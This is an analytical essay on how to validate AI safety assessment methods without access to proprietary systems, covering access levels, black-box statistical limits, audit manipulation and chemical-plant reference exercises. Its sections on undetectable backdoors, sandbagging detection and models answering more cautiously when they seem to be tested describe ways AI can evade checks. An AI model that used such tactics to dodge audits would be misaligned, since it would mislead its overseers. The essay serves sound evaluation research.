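# Validating AI safety assessment methods when the real systems are proprietary

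## What it takes to validate an assessment method

Validating an assessment method means finding out whether its results are correct. An assessment method is any procedure for judging the safety of an AI system, including risk analyses, in which experts work out what could go wrong and how likely it is; audits, in which outsiders check a company's systems and practices; test suites (or benchmarks), which score a model on a fixed set of questions; and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weak points. Companies use the results when deciding whether to release a model, and governments increasingly ask for them.

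The usual way to validate an assessment method is to try it on cases where the answer is already known. A hospital evaluating a new blood test, for example, runs it on patients whose diagnosis has been established by biopsy and counts how often the test is right. This is hard to do for AI because the most capable systems belong to a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that keep the inner workings private, choose who may examine them, and often have a say in what outsiders publish. A team that invents a new way to audit such systems generally cannot try it on one. Giving outsiders full access would solve only part of the problem, because even the company that built a system has no complete list of its faults.

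*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a procedure for turning test results into a decision to deploy, restrict or stop an AI system. The procedure has thirteen diagnostic dimensions, eight authorisation rules and expiry dates for evidence. Srivastava demonstrates it on an invented agent that issues refunds, but acknowledges that no part of it has yet been tested empirically and lists seven hypotheses for others to test. The refund example shows that someone can follow the procedure from start to finish. Because Srivastava built the weakness into the invented agent, the example cannot show how often the procedure would miss a weakness in a real company's agent.

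Older industries have not settled how to validate their assessment methods either. Many use quantitative risk analysis, which estimates the likelihood and consequences of accidents numerically, to design and license hazardous plants. Yet Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, found comparatively little academic research on whether such analyses are valid. *Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2011) applied criteria of reliability and validity to three cases, one of them the siting of a liquefied-gas plant, and concluded that the criteria are "not in general satisfied". Defenders of the technique reply that critics have bad analyses in mind, but Alexander, of the University of York, points out that telling good ones from bad is a black art. AI assessors who borrow methods from these fields therefore face the same unsolved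 validation problem.

### Two questions that look alike

Whether a system is safe is a separate question from whether the method used to assess it works. If an audit finds nothing wrong, the system may be sound, or the audit may be unable to detect the kind of fault the system has, and the report would be the same in both cases.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) showed how this can happen when they checked their own work in *Auditing the Audit*. Their method edits the questions in a safety benchmark. The score should stay the same when an edit keeps the meaning and usually change when an edit alters it; otherwise the benchmark may be measuring something else. They tried this on five benchmarks and two small open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In one combination of model and benchmark, the software that extracted answers from the model's text could read only 44% of them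 and marked the other 56% as wrong. On two benchmarks, an edit to the answer labels never reached the text used for scoring, so the "edited" questions were identical to the originals and the model looked more consistent than the evidence justified. Fixing the errors introduced another one. A reader could not have spotted any of these errors from the final figures. The study covered only two models and 200 questions per benchmark, so it shows that such errors happen but not how common they are.

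*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes an experiment designed to test the method itself. The research team sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probability estimates to review, after falsifying three of them and the reasoning behind them. The number of falsified estimates the expert challenges is evidence of how well expert review works as a check on risk estimates, regardless of how dangerous AI-assisted hacking is.

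### What there is to measure

Ground truth is the correct answer about a system's faults, known independently of the method under test. If the only evidence for a fault is that the method flagged it, checking the method against that evidence is circular.

Once the ground truth is known, two rates describe how well a method performs. Sensitivity is the share of flawed systems that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound systems that it wrongly flags. Both are needed, since a method that flags every system has perfect sensitivity but a false-positive rate of 100%.

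Both figures are very imprecise when a trial is small. If a method catches 8 of 10 known flaws, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the count, runs from about 44% to 97%, so the method might miss more than half of all flaws or almost none. Catching 80 out of 100 would narrow the range to about 71% to 87%. The same applies to false alarms. *Diagnostic Yield and Incremental Value of 16S rRNA Gene PCR and Sequencing*, a 2026 review of a test for infected heart valves, includes a study with no false positives among 11 uninfected cases, where the interval still allows a false-positive rate of up to 28.5%.

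Medical research has reporting rules to address this. In dentistry, the *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* require researchers to report the interval, because small studies can otherwise lead to over-optimism. AI research has been slower to adopt this practice. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review by Bean and colleagues, who found that only 16% of 445 articles on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

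A method's sensitivity may vary with the kind of flaw it is used to detect. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested a statistical check for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The check looks for patterns of answers that fit badly with a model's overall level. The paper set the threshold so that the check would flag 10% of 171 genuine models, which fixed the false-positive rate in advance. The check flagged 8 of 10 runs when the underperformance was targeted and the prompt offered an incentive for it, but 2 of 11 when the underperformance was uniform and the prompt was plain. A trial on one kind of flaw is therefore weak evidence of how well a method detects another.

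The probability that a flagged system is actually flawed also depends on how common flaws are. If 50 of 1,000 systems are flawed, a method with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate would flag 40 of the flawed systems and 95 of the sound ones, so about seven in ten flags would be false alarms. Nobody knows what proportion of frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models) are flawed.

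Reliability is the degree to which a method gives the same result when it is repeated or when different teams use it. Researchers can measure it without ground truth, which makes it attractive when they can't access the real systems. But results can agree and still be wrong if every team overlooks the same problem, just as a bathroom scale can read three kilos too high every time.

The scale lacks validity. A method has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes two ways to look for it. Scores should agree with other measures of the same property (convergent evidence) and should not track measures of something different (discriminant evidence). Safety benchmarks have trouble with both. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites studies which found that many safety scores correlate strongly with general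 capability and that results on one benchmark barely generalise to another. The definitions may be part of the problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 38% of the benchmarks it reviewed ground their definitions in an established framework, regulation or societal standard.

External validity is whether a result from a test setting holds for the real systems. It is usually the hardest property to establish for proprietary AI, because someone has to examine the real systems to confirm it.

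### Four kinds of access

What assessors can find depends heavily on their access to the system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and added a category for everything that surrounds a model. These terms have remained in use, though there is dispute over whether black-box access can ever suffice.

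| Access | What the assessor has | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated attacks that need nothing but queries |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as output probabilities or some activations (the model's intermediate calculations) | More precise estimates of how often a behaviour occurs; attacks that use the probabilities as a guide |
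| White-box | The full model: weights (its trained parameters), activations and gradients (how outputs respond to small changes) | Stronger attacks, study of internal mechanisms, further training to bring out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, logs, documents, staff | Tracing a fault to its origin; comparing written policy with practice |

Two classifications from January 2026 build on these terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines model access with information about the model. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The paper treats time separately, and time can be the tightest limit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose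 AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade whole audits on four assurance levels and list what each level would miss. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks and accepts most company statements at face value, so it can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out but not a gap between the company's documents and what its staff do. The second level takes months and includes rerunning some of the company's own evaluations, which can expose cherry-picked results. The third involves years of white-box access. The fourth should detect deliberate deception, but they consider it infeasible today. They also report that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access.

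Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count reading a model's written reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues list it as grey-box in their glossary. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning (further training on new examples) as white-box, but Charnock and colleagues classify it as partly grey-box. Two reports of a "black-box audit" may therefore rest on quite different evidence.

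A more serious limitation is that both schemes grade what an assessor can see without measuring how often the assessor is right. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. This is plausible, and studies of open-weight models support it, but measuring the gain for a particular method would require trials with known faults at each level of access.

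### Why companies restrict access

Companies restrict access to their models partly for commercial reasons. A model's training data mix and design are trade secrets, and even modest access can reveal them. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use output probabilities to infer details of a model's size and architecture. This secrecy makes external validity harder to establish. Researchers who cannot examine a proprietary model often study an open one instead, but without knowing how the company built the proprietary model, they cannot tell how closely the open one resembles it.

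Companies may also withhold material for security reasons. Records of successful attacks would help future attackers, and a thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without its safeguards. In fields such as biosecurity, the test questions may be hazardous. When a company withholds such material, a second team cannot repeat the tests, and the method's reliability remains unknown.

User privacy mostly affects access to the logs, because privacy law limits who may see some of the data. Evaluators would use the logs to check whether faults that testing predicted occurred in use, and to find faults that testing missed. Without the logs, they are unlikely to be able to estimate a method's sensitivity under real conditions.

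Legal exposure is the most direct obstacle to obtaining ground truth. The best material for validating a method is a set of faults that a company has already confirmed, but plaintiffs could use written records of those faults against the company. Brundage and colleagues discuss safe harbours, which reduce the penalty for a firm that finds, discloses and corrects a violation. They add that export controls may keep some information from foreign nationals.

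Technical arrangements can ease some of this. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an assessor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested secure hardware that keeps the model private from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions private from the model's owner, though only on small systems not in production. Such tools address theft but not a company's reluctance to have a fault on record.

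### Four tests for evidence about a method

Evidence that an assessment method works is stronger when the ground truth is known, the case resembles the real system, the assessor is independent, and others can check the result. It rarely does well on all four criteria, because the cases that researchers control most fully tend to be the least like a commercial product.

Ground truth is most reliable when someone planted the fault and recorded it. Expert agreement is a weaker substitute, because experts may share a mistake. For some properties, there is nothing to compare against. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which examines evaluations of properties such as situational awareness, omits comparison with a validated standard because none exists.

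Resemblance depends on more than the model, because a deployed system also has instructions, filters, tools and permissions, any of which can change between the test and the release. The test itself may also alter the system's behaviour. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports work from August 2026 by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, which gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person asking appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but they suggest that tests run inside an AI company could make a model look more cautious than it would be with other users.

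Independence here means independence from both the company and the assessment method. An assessor may depend on the company for access, money or future invitations. Assessors who work inside the company get a better view but may become less detached. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, piloted this kind of assessment in March 2026. Independence from the method gets less attention. The people who invented a procedure usually run its first trials, and they know which faults they built it to find.

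Others can check an assessment method only if enough detail is published for a second team to repeat the work or find the error in it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that reports state what limits on access and publication applied, and how their authors dealt with the risk that unfavourable evaluations go unpublished. This risk matters a good deal for validation because if ten teams try a method on proprietary systems and only the two successes are published, the method will seem to work every time.

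## What can be proved from a system's outputs alone

Researchers can prove some things about an assessment method mathematically before anyone tries it on a real system, which is useful when companies won't allow a trial. Most of the theory deals with black-box methods, because outside assessors usually have only black-box access. But every theorem depends on assumptions, and it is often unclear whether a commercial AI product satisfies them.

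### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an assessor sends a system n queries and finds nothing wrong with any of the answers. The system may still fail sometimes, and the assessor wants to know how often. If it fails on a fraction p of queries, and the queries are independent of one another, the chance of n clean answers is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because a system with a higher rate would have failed at least once more than 95% of the time. The solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for large n is very close to 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.)

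After 3,000 answers with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If people use the system 10 million times a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the assessor would need 30 million answers with no failures.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) reverses the calculation to find how many queries it takes to catch a given fault. To have a probability of at least 1 − η of seeing a fault that affects a fraction ε of queries, an assessor needs ln(1/η)/ε random queries, which at 95% is again about 3/ε. The assessor can therefore calculate the sensitivity of a random test without running a trial. With 3,000 queries, the assessor has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 queries, but only a 26% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 10,000.

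Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions, and the 3/n limit on the failure rate needs several. The queries have to be independent, so 100 questions reworded 30 times each do not count as 3,000 independent queries. The assessor also has to recognise failures. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. Finally, the queries must come from the same mix as real use, which outsiders can rarely arrange because only the company knows what its users ask. Test suites don't match that mix because their designers fill them with difficult or dangerous requests. A clean result on such a suite is reassuring about those requests but does not set a limit on the failure rate in real use.

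A failure rate estimated from outputs alone can be far too low. Srivastava considers a system that behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain trigger inputs, such as a self-driving car that is unsafe only in snow. Suppose the system always fails on a trigger, and triggers make up 1 in 100,000 test queries but 1 in 10 real ones. An assessor who runs 3,000 test queries has a 97% chance of seeing no failures, and would then report a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 when the true rate is a hundred times higher. A better analysis of the same answers would not help much. By Srivastava's theorem, if the system is equally likely to be the unsafe one or a safe one, any estimate of its failure rate will be off by at least 2.4 percentage points on average.

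That theorem covers assessors who sample from a fixed set of test conditions. For assessors who choose each query based on earlier answers, Srivastava proves only a much smaller unavoidable error, proportional to the chance that a single query hits a trigger. A larger unavoidable error requires a trigger hidden by cryptography. Srivastava also calculates how many samples would suffice for a white-box assessor, but defines that assessor as able to sample from real use, so the comparison with black-box assessors doesn't isolate the benefit of seeing inside the model.

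### The audit as a hypothesis test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical procedure for deciding whether data contradict a starting assumption. This assumption, or null hypothesis, is either that the system complies with some requirement or that it doesn't. The auditor collects evidence, picks a rule for turning it into a verdict, and sets a tolerance, which is the highest false-positive rate they will accept. They also need a statistical model, meaning assumptions about where the inputs come from and what kind of algorithm produces the outputs. Without these assumptions, the test's sensitivity and false-positive rate are undefined.

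Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption because whoever wants to overturn it has to supply the evidence. A company therefore has a reason to hand over data only if the law presumes that its system does not comply. Legislators can overlook the choice of null hypothesis. New York City's hiring-audit law, for example, calls for statistically significant results without specifying one.

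The choice of presumption also changes what the same test can show. Suppose a system must fail no more than once in 1,000 queries, and the auditor tests 3,000 queries with a 5% tolerance for wrongly rejecting the presumption. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, a test with no failures is just enough to reject that presumption. If the auditor presumes compliance, the same result does not reject the presumption, but does not confirm it either, because a hypothesis test can only reject a null hypothesis. Rejecting compliance would take at least seven failures. The audit would therefore catch a system that fails at twice the allowed rate only 39% of the time, compared with more than 99% of the time if it used 30,000 queries.

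An auditor testing a requirement about rates can make the test more sensitive by asking more questions and by choosing later queries in light of earlier answers. Cen and Alur doubt that such audits need more than black-box access once the auditor knows the distribution of inputs. Further access helps when the outputs would look much the same whether or not the system complies. Cen and Alur suggest that this may apply to audits of privacy, or of whether a company has removed someone's data from a model. Further access also helps with requirements about the worst answer a system could give, because random queries seldom find that answer and an auditor who can see the model's gradients can search for it more efficiently.

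Repeating audits makes a false alarm more likely. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests on a fully compliant system, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one.

### Owners who adapt to the audit

The calculations so far assume that the owner doesn't alter the system's answers, but a company that faces a penalty may do so. Most theorems about such alterations concern fairness audits of systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The usual measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates.

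An owner who knows the audit questions can hide a gap between two groups by changing very few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that the minimum number of changes is the gap to be hidden multiplied by the number of people in the smaller group. In an audit of 400 people split evenly between two groups, two changed answers are enough to hide a gap of one percentage point. If the auditor included 20 questions to which they already knew the system's true answer, these would expose the two changes only about 10% of the time, even if the owner couldn't tell them apart from the rest. Godinot and colleagues propose that the owner answer a much larger pool of questions without learning which ones count, so that hiding the same gap takes many more changes.

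Knowing roughly what honest answers look like can also help an auditor, but only if the owner doesn't know what the auditor knows. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that an owner who knows what the auditor expects can always give answers that look both fair and honest, provided at least one fair system would match those expectations. A private set of correctly labelled cases limits how much unfairness the owner can hide, but a public benchmark doesn't, because the owner can read it too.

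An owner might instead behave well during the audit and replace the model afterwards. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues study an owner who may switch models freely as long as the new one repeats the answers already on record. They prove that if the owner's models can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions gives a stronger guarantee than picking them at random. That guarantee is weak, because if the audit covers 10% of each group, two models that both match the record could have parity gaps that differ by 1.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. In their experiments on three datasets, more flexible models were easier to manipulate, while simple linear models allowed little manipulation on the two larger datasets.

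A second source of information may therefore help an auditor more than better questions. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023, since revised), Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that an auditor who relies on a single interface run by the owner cannot detect manipulated answers that meet the fairness threshold. Comparing the interface's answers with an independent record of what users received makes detection possible, even when the two sources match imperfectly. In a simulation on income data, the auditor had a 70% chance of detecting manipulation after cross-checking 127 of 750 queries. The advantage disappears if the auditor relies on the owner's figure for how often the two sources should disagree by accident.

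All of these theorems assume that the auditor is trustworthy. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an auditor who colludes with the owner, which earlier work on manipulation did not consider.

The numbers apply to yes-or-no decisions and one measure of fairness, so they do not transfer directly to a chatbot's safety tests. But the basic problem is the same, because a company that recognises the test questions can arrange good answers to them without changing how the system treats anyone else.

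### Faults that queries cannot find

A backdoor is a concealed mechanism that makes a model misbehave when an input contains a particular trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious developer can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that no black-box test that runs in a feasible amount of time, including any invented in the future, will reveal it. Without the developer's secret key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

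White-box access is not always enough either. For certain simple networks built on random features, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even one that uses the full weights and training data. Their proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and they leave open whether the same is possible with more popular training methods.

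*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) limits how far this pessimism extends. In most research on backdoors in language models, the attacker installs the trigger by attaching chosen labels or responses to some of the training examples. Kaneko proves that if the trigger enters the model only this way, a white-box defender can reconstruct the rule behind it by repeating the attacker's training procedure. The defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same distribution. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this result. But an auditor who has no reason to suspect a backdoor will not have examples of its trigger, so the theorem is more useful for investigating a known backdoor than for discovering one.

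These theorems show what a determined developer could do, but not how often developers do it. They still matter for validation because an assessment method might catch every planted flaw in a trial and yet be unable to find a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

### When the interface serves something else

A black-box result applies to whatever system answered the queries, which may not be the one the interface names or the one users get. Most documented cases of such a mismatch come from social media. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues recount a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the advertisements that appeared. The regulators saw a cleaner library, and Meta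 avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

Other mismatches may have been innocent. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of its effect on political polarization. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between the data available through TikTok's official interface and what the public saw. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues note that such discrepancies were discovered only because a second source was available for comparison.

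None of these cases involves a chatbot, so they can't show how often AI companies' interfaces serve a different model from the one named. But an AI company could easily create a mismatch without meaning to, for instance by updating a model under the same name or by adding a filter to its app but not to the interface that assessors use. An assessor who has only outputs can compare answers from the app and the interface but cannot confirm which model produced either set. Cen and Alur claim that what an AI system does in a black-box audit is sure to match what it does in real use. The social media cases are evidence against that claim, and Cen and Alur themselves list manipulation as an unsolved problem.

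### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur consider it the minimum an auditor should have, and adequate for many purposes. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, defended black-box auditing more bluntly in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She thinks an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and the people who fix it should find out why.

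The distinction answers several objections. Casper and colleagues object that black-box access keeps auditors from studying a system's components separately, produces unreliable explanations of its decisions, and offers little help with repairs. O'Neil largely agrees, but she doesn't consider these problems the auditor's responsibility, and she adds that an auditor who also did the repairs would have a conflict of interest. Her answer is a good one when the aim is to establish that harm occurs. For example, if a lender turns away qualified applicants from one group, an auditor can show it from the decisions alone.

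Evidence from outputs alone is less useful when someone needs an explanation of how the system reached its decision. Casper and colleagues note that people harmed by automated decisions in the European Union may have a right to such an explanation. Studying a system's components can also help detect harm. If a separate filter blocks a model's dangerous answers, an auditor who sees only the filtered output cannot tell how the model would behave in a product without the filter.

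Casper and colleagues also argue that black-box audits can miss harm altogether, because a system has too many possible inputs to test and auditors have to guess which ones matter. O'Neil replies that she avoids guessing by using all the historical data she can get on how the system treated real people. This largely solves the sampling problem behind the 3/n limit, because the cases come from actual use. But O'Neil gets such data from companies that hire her or from regulators who can insist on it, and a new language model has no history before its release. Even a long record may be little help in predicting rare failures or attacks that nobody has tried yet.

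Casper and colleagues also disagree with O'Neil about systems that pass tests for the wrong reasons. They warn that a system can pass a statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to them. O'Neil says an auditor needn't care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a good battery of tests. She is right about biased reasoning that never affects a decision. Adjusted answers are harder to dismiss, because the theorems on manipulation show that an owner who recognises the test cases can make an unfair system pass consistently.

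Another reason for white-box access, separate from explanation, is that it may help evaluators find more faults. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 through white-box searches on an open model, then transferred those attacks to the closed ones. They also suggest looking inside a model to check for sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's views. If a classifier could not tell from the model's internal activations whether a user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against political pandering than any set of sample answers, provided the classifier was good enough to find the information if it were there.

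Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that a model's behaviour varies too much between deployments for external testing to cover. They want evaluators to inspect the model's internals for harmful capabilities that exist regardless of how a company deploys it. This could reveal what a model can do, but whether it causes harm would still depend on the application, and they acknowledge that risk is hard to assess without knowing the deployment.

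Cen and Alur's strongest argument for black-box access is that outputs are evidence about the particular system under audit. Training data and code are less conclusive, because the same data or procedure can produce models that behave quite differently. This is a good reason to insist on black-box access, but not to rely on it alone. They accept that an auditor cannot learn from outputs what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and under much of US law, blame depends partly on intent.

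## Invented and disguised case studies

Researchers who cannot access a company's system can instead write a description of one and ask assessors to analyse that. When several teams analyse the same description so that the organisers can compare their results, it serves as a reference case. The best evidence about what such cases can reveal comes from chemical safety, where analysts have used them since the 1980s and plant owners also have secrets to protect.

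### How a reference case is built

Organisers can disguise a real system or make one up. ASSURANCE, a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001, used a real ammonia store whose owners insisted that nobody should be able to identify it. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) explains that the organisers changed the plant's surroundings and weather and gave it extra neighbours. They added the neighbours partly to avoid exaggerating the differences between teams, because risk models disagree most about low doses far from a plant, and partly to bring out differences that might otherwise stay hidden. These two reasons are hard to reconcile, but either way the invented population affected how much the teams seemed to disagree.

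All the teams received the same documents and went on the same site visit, which lasted two days according to *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000). They could ask the plant further questions, and all the teams saw the answers. Where questions remained open, the teams adopted common assumptions.

*Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007) describes an exercise called BEQUAR that started from an existing risk analysis of a Hungarian plant. The organisers moved the plant to a fictional setting and altered some of the data, assumptions and calculations in the analysis. Synthetic datasets made from real records use a similar idea.

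In *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, Ham, Marangon and colleagues invented a hydrogen refuelling station with apartments, a school and shops nearby. They kept the case simple and told participants to assume that some equipment could not start a leak. Such simplifications make a case manageable but limit what it can test, since no method can get credit for finding a hazard that the instructions rule out.

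### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The ammonia store in ASSURANCE supplied a fertiliser factory. It could hold 15,000 tonnes in a refrigerated tank and 1,000 tonnes in ten pressurised tanks. Seven teams from six countries analysed it, each with its own methods. Their lists of possible accidents differed substantially in detail, but according to the organisers, every list included the most important accidents.

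The teams then analysed the same 11 accidents, and six teams estimated how often these would happen. Five of them estimated how often one 10-inch pipe would rupture, and their figures ranged from 2 in 100 million to 4 in 10,000 per year, a 20,000-fold difference.

Much of this gap came from assumptions about the pipe's length and hours of use rather than how often pipes break. The basic calculation multiplies a failure rate per metre by the length of the pipe and by the share of the year in which it is in use. The team with the lowest estimate assumed a failure rate of 1 in 10 million per metre, a length of 100 metres, and 20 hours of use a year. Another team assumed 2 in 10 million, 900 metres and continuous use, and got 1.7 in 10,000. These two estimates differ by a factor of about 8,000. The failure rate contributes a factor of 2, the length 9, and the hours of use more than 400. The highest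 estimate came from a team that considered only 10 metres of pipe but included the chance of something hitting it, which accounted for most of the result.

Lauridsen and colleagues found several other causes of disagreement. Teams used different databases of failure rates, or took different numbers from the same one. Only some teams counted the valves and flanges attached to a pipe, and only some corrected for corrosion and vibration. The organisers blamed part of the spread on the exercise, because the teams had little contact with plant staff and the descriptions of the accidents were ambiguous. They therefore told every team what to assume about pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and asked for new estimates. The table gives the results for five of the accidents (10⁻⁸ a year is once in 100 million years).

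| Accident | First estimates, per year | Highest ÷ lowest | With shared assumptions, per year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture of the 10-inch pipe | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,800 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 44 |
| Rupture of the refrigerated tank | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 50 |
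| Rupture or disconnection at the truck unloading arm | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 14,000 |
| Catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,100 |

The shared assumptions removed most of the disagreement about pipes. The highest estimate was no more than 50 times the lowest for seven of the 11 accidents, up from three. The disagreement about the truck unloading arm hardly changed. One team had split that accident into four causes, including an accidental movement of the truck, but could find failure data for only one, so its estimate depended mostly on guesses about the other three. The spread of estimates for the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold, although Lauridsen and colleagues name the unloading arm as the only exception to the general improvement.

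For AI, the first estimates may be more instructive than the second. Outside assessors often lack details of how a company uses an AI system, just as these teams didn't know how many hours a pipe was in use. If assessors have to guess in real assessments, the disagreement their guesses cause is part of how the method performs.

The six teams agreed better on how to rank the accidents by likelihood than on how often each would happen. Four of them rated a break at the ship unloading arm the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues report full agreement that the rupture of a truck's tank was the least likely, although one team's figures made the 10-inch pipe accident even less likely. An agreed ranking is useful for deciding which hazard to deal with first, but the teams may have agreed partly because they drew on many of the same published failure rates.

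The seventh team counted how many independent things would have to go wrong before each accident could happen, instead of estimating frequencies, and reached very different conclusions. It ranked the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship unloading arm among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting barriers is not enough without judging how good each one is. The criticism is fair, but the exercise could not show which ranking was right because nobody knew the true frequencies.

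The teams also disagreed about how far an accident would reach. For a ship's tank rupturing in a light wind, their estimates of the distance at which the gas could still kill about 1% of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. They differed because the behaviour of liquid ammonia spilled on water was poorly understood, and estimates of the share that would evaporate ran from 8% to 60%. For the refrigerated tank, the teams disagreed mainly because they interpreted the wording differently. Some took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that all the contents would escape at once, others assumed that the concrete outer wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof would fail.

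These differences would matter to a planner deciding where to allow housing. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, one team's figures would put the edge of the inner safety zone at 570 metres and another's at 3,800 metres. The uncertainty a team stated for its own results might not have warned the planner. Lauridsen and colleagues recall that in an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, the error range each team gave was significantly narrower than the differences between teams.

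### How far shared rules help

ASSURANCE followed a 1988–1990 exercise with 11 teams. Markert and colleagues report that the earlier exercise's results also differed very widely, but that the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, includes a plan from that exercise for separating two of the causes. One team would run SAFETI, a risk-analysis package, in a fast mode and again in a detailed mode, and the Dutch environment ministry would repeat the fast run. Differences between the two fast runs would come from the teams, while differences between the first team's two runs would come from the method. In ASSURANCE, each team used its own methods, so it is hard to tell whether an odd result reflects the method or the team.

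Teams' results can agree much more closely if the teams follow the same guidelines. Ale, Golbach and colleagues (2002) compared five sets of tools on a hypothetical plant at a randomly chosen place in the Netherlands in *Benchmark risk analysis models*. They asked the participants to follow the "coloured books", a set of Dutch guidelines, and the results largely agreed to within a factor of ten. Every participant departed from the books somewhere, because of its software, for practical reasons or on principle. The differences were largest where the methods were least established.

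Ale and colleagues consider this a great improvement on earlier exercises, and the results are indeed much more consistent. The exercise is good evidence that the guidelines make results repeatable, but much weaker evidence that they make them correct, because teams that take the same failure rate from the same book will agree on it whether or not it is right.

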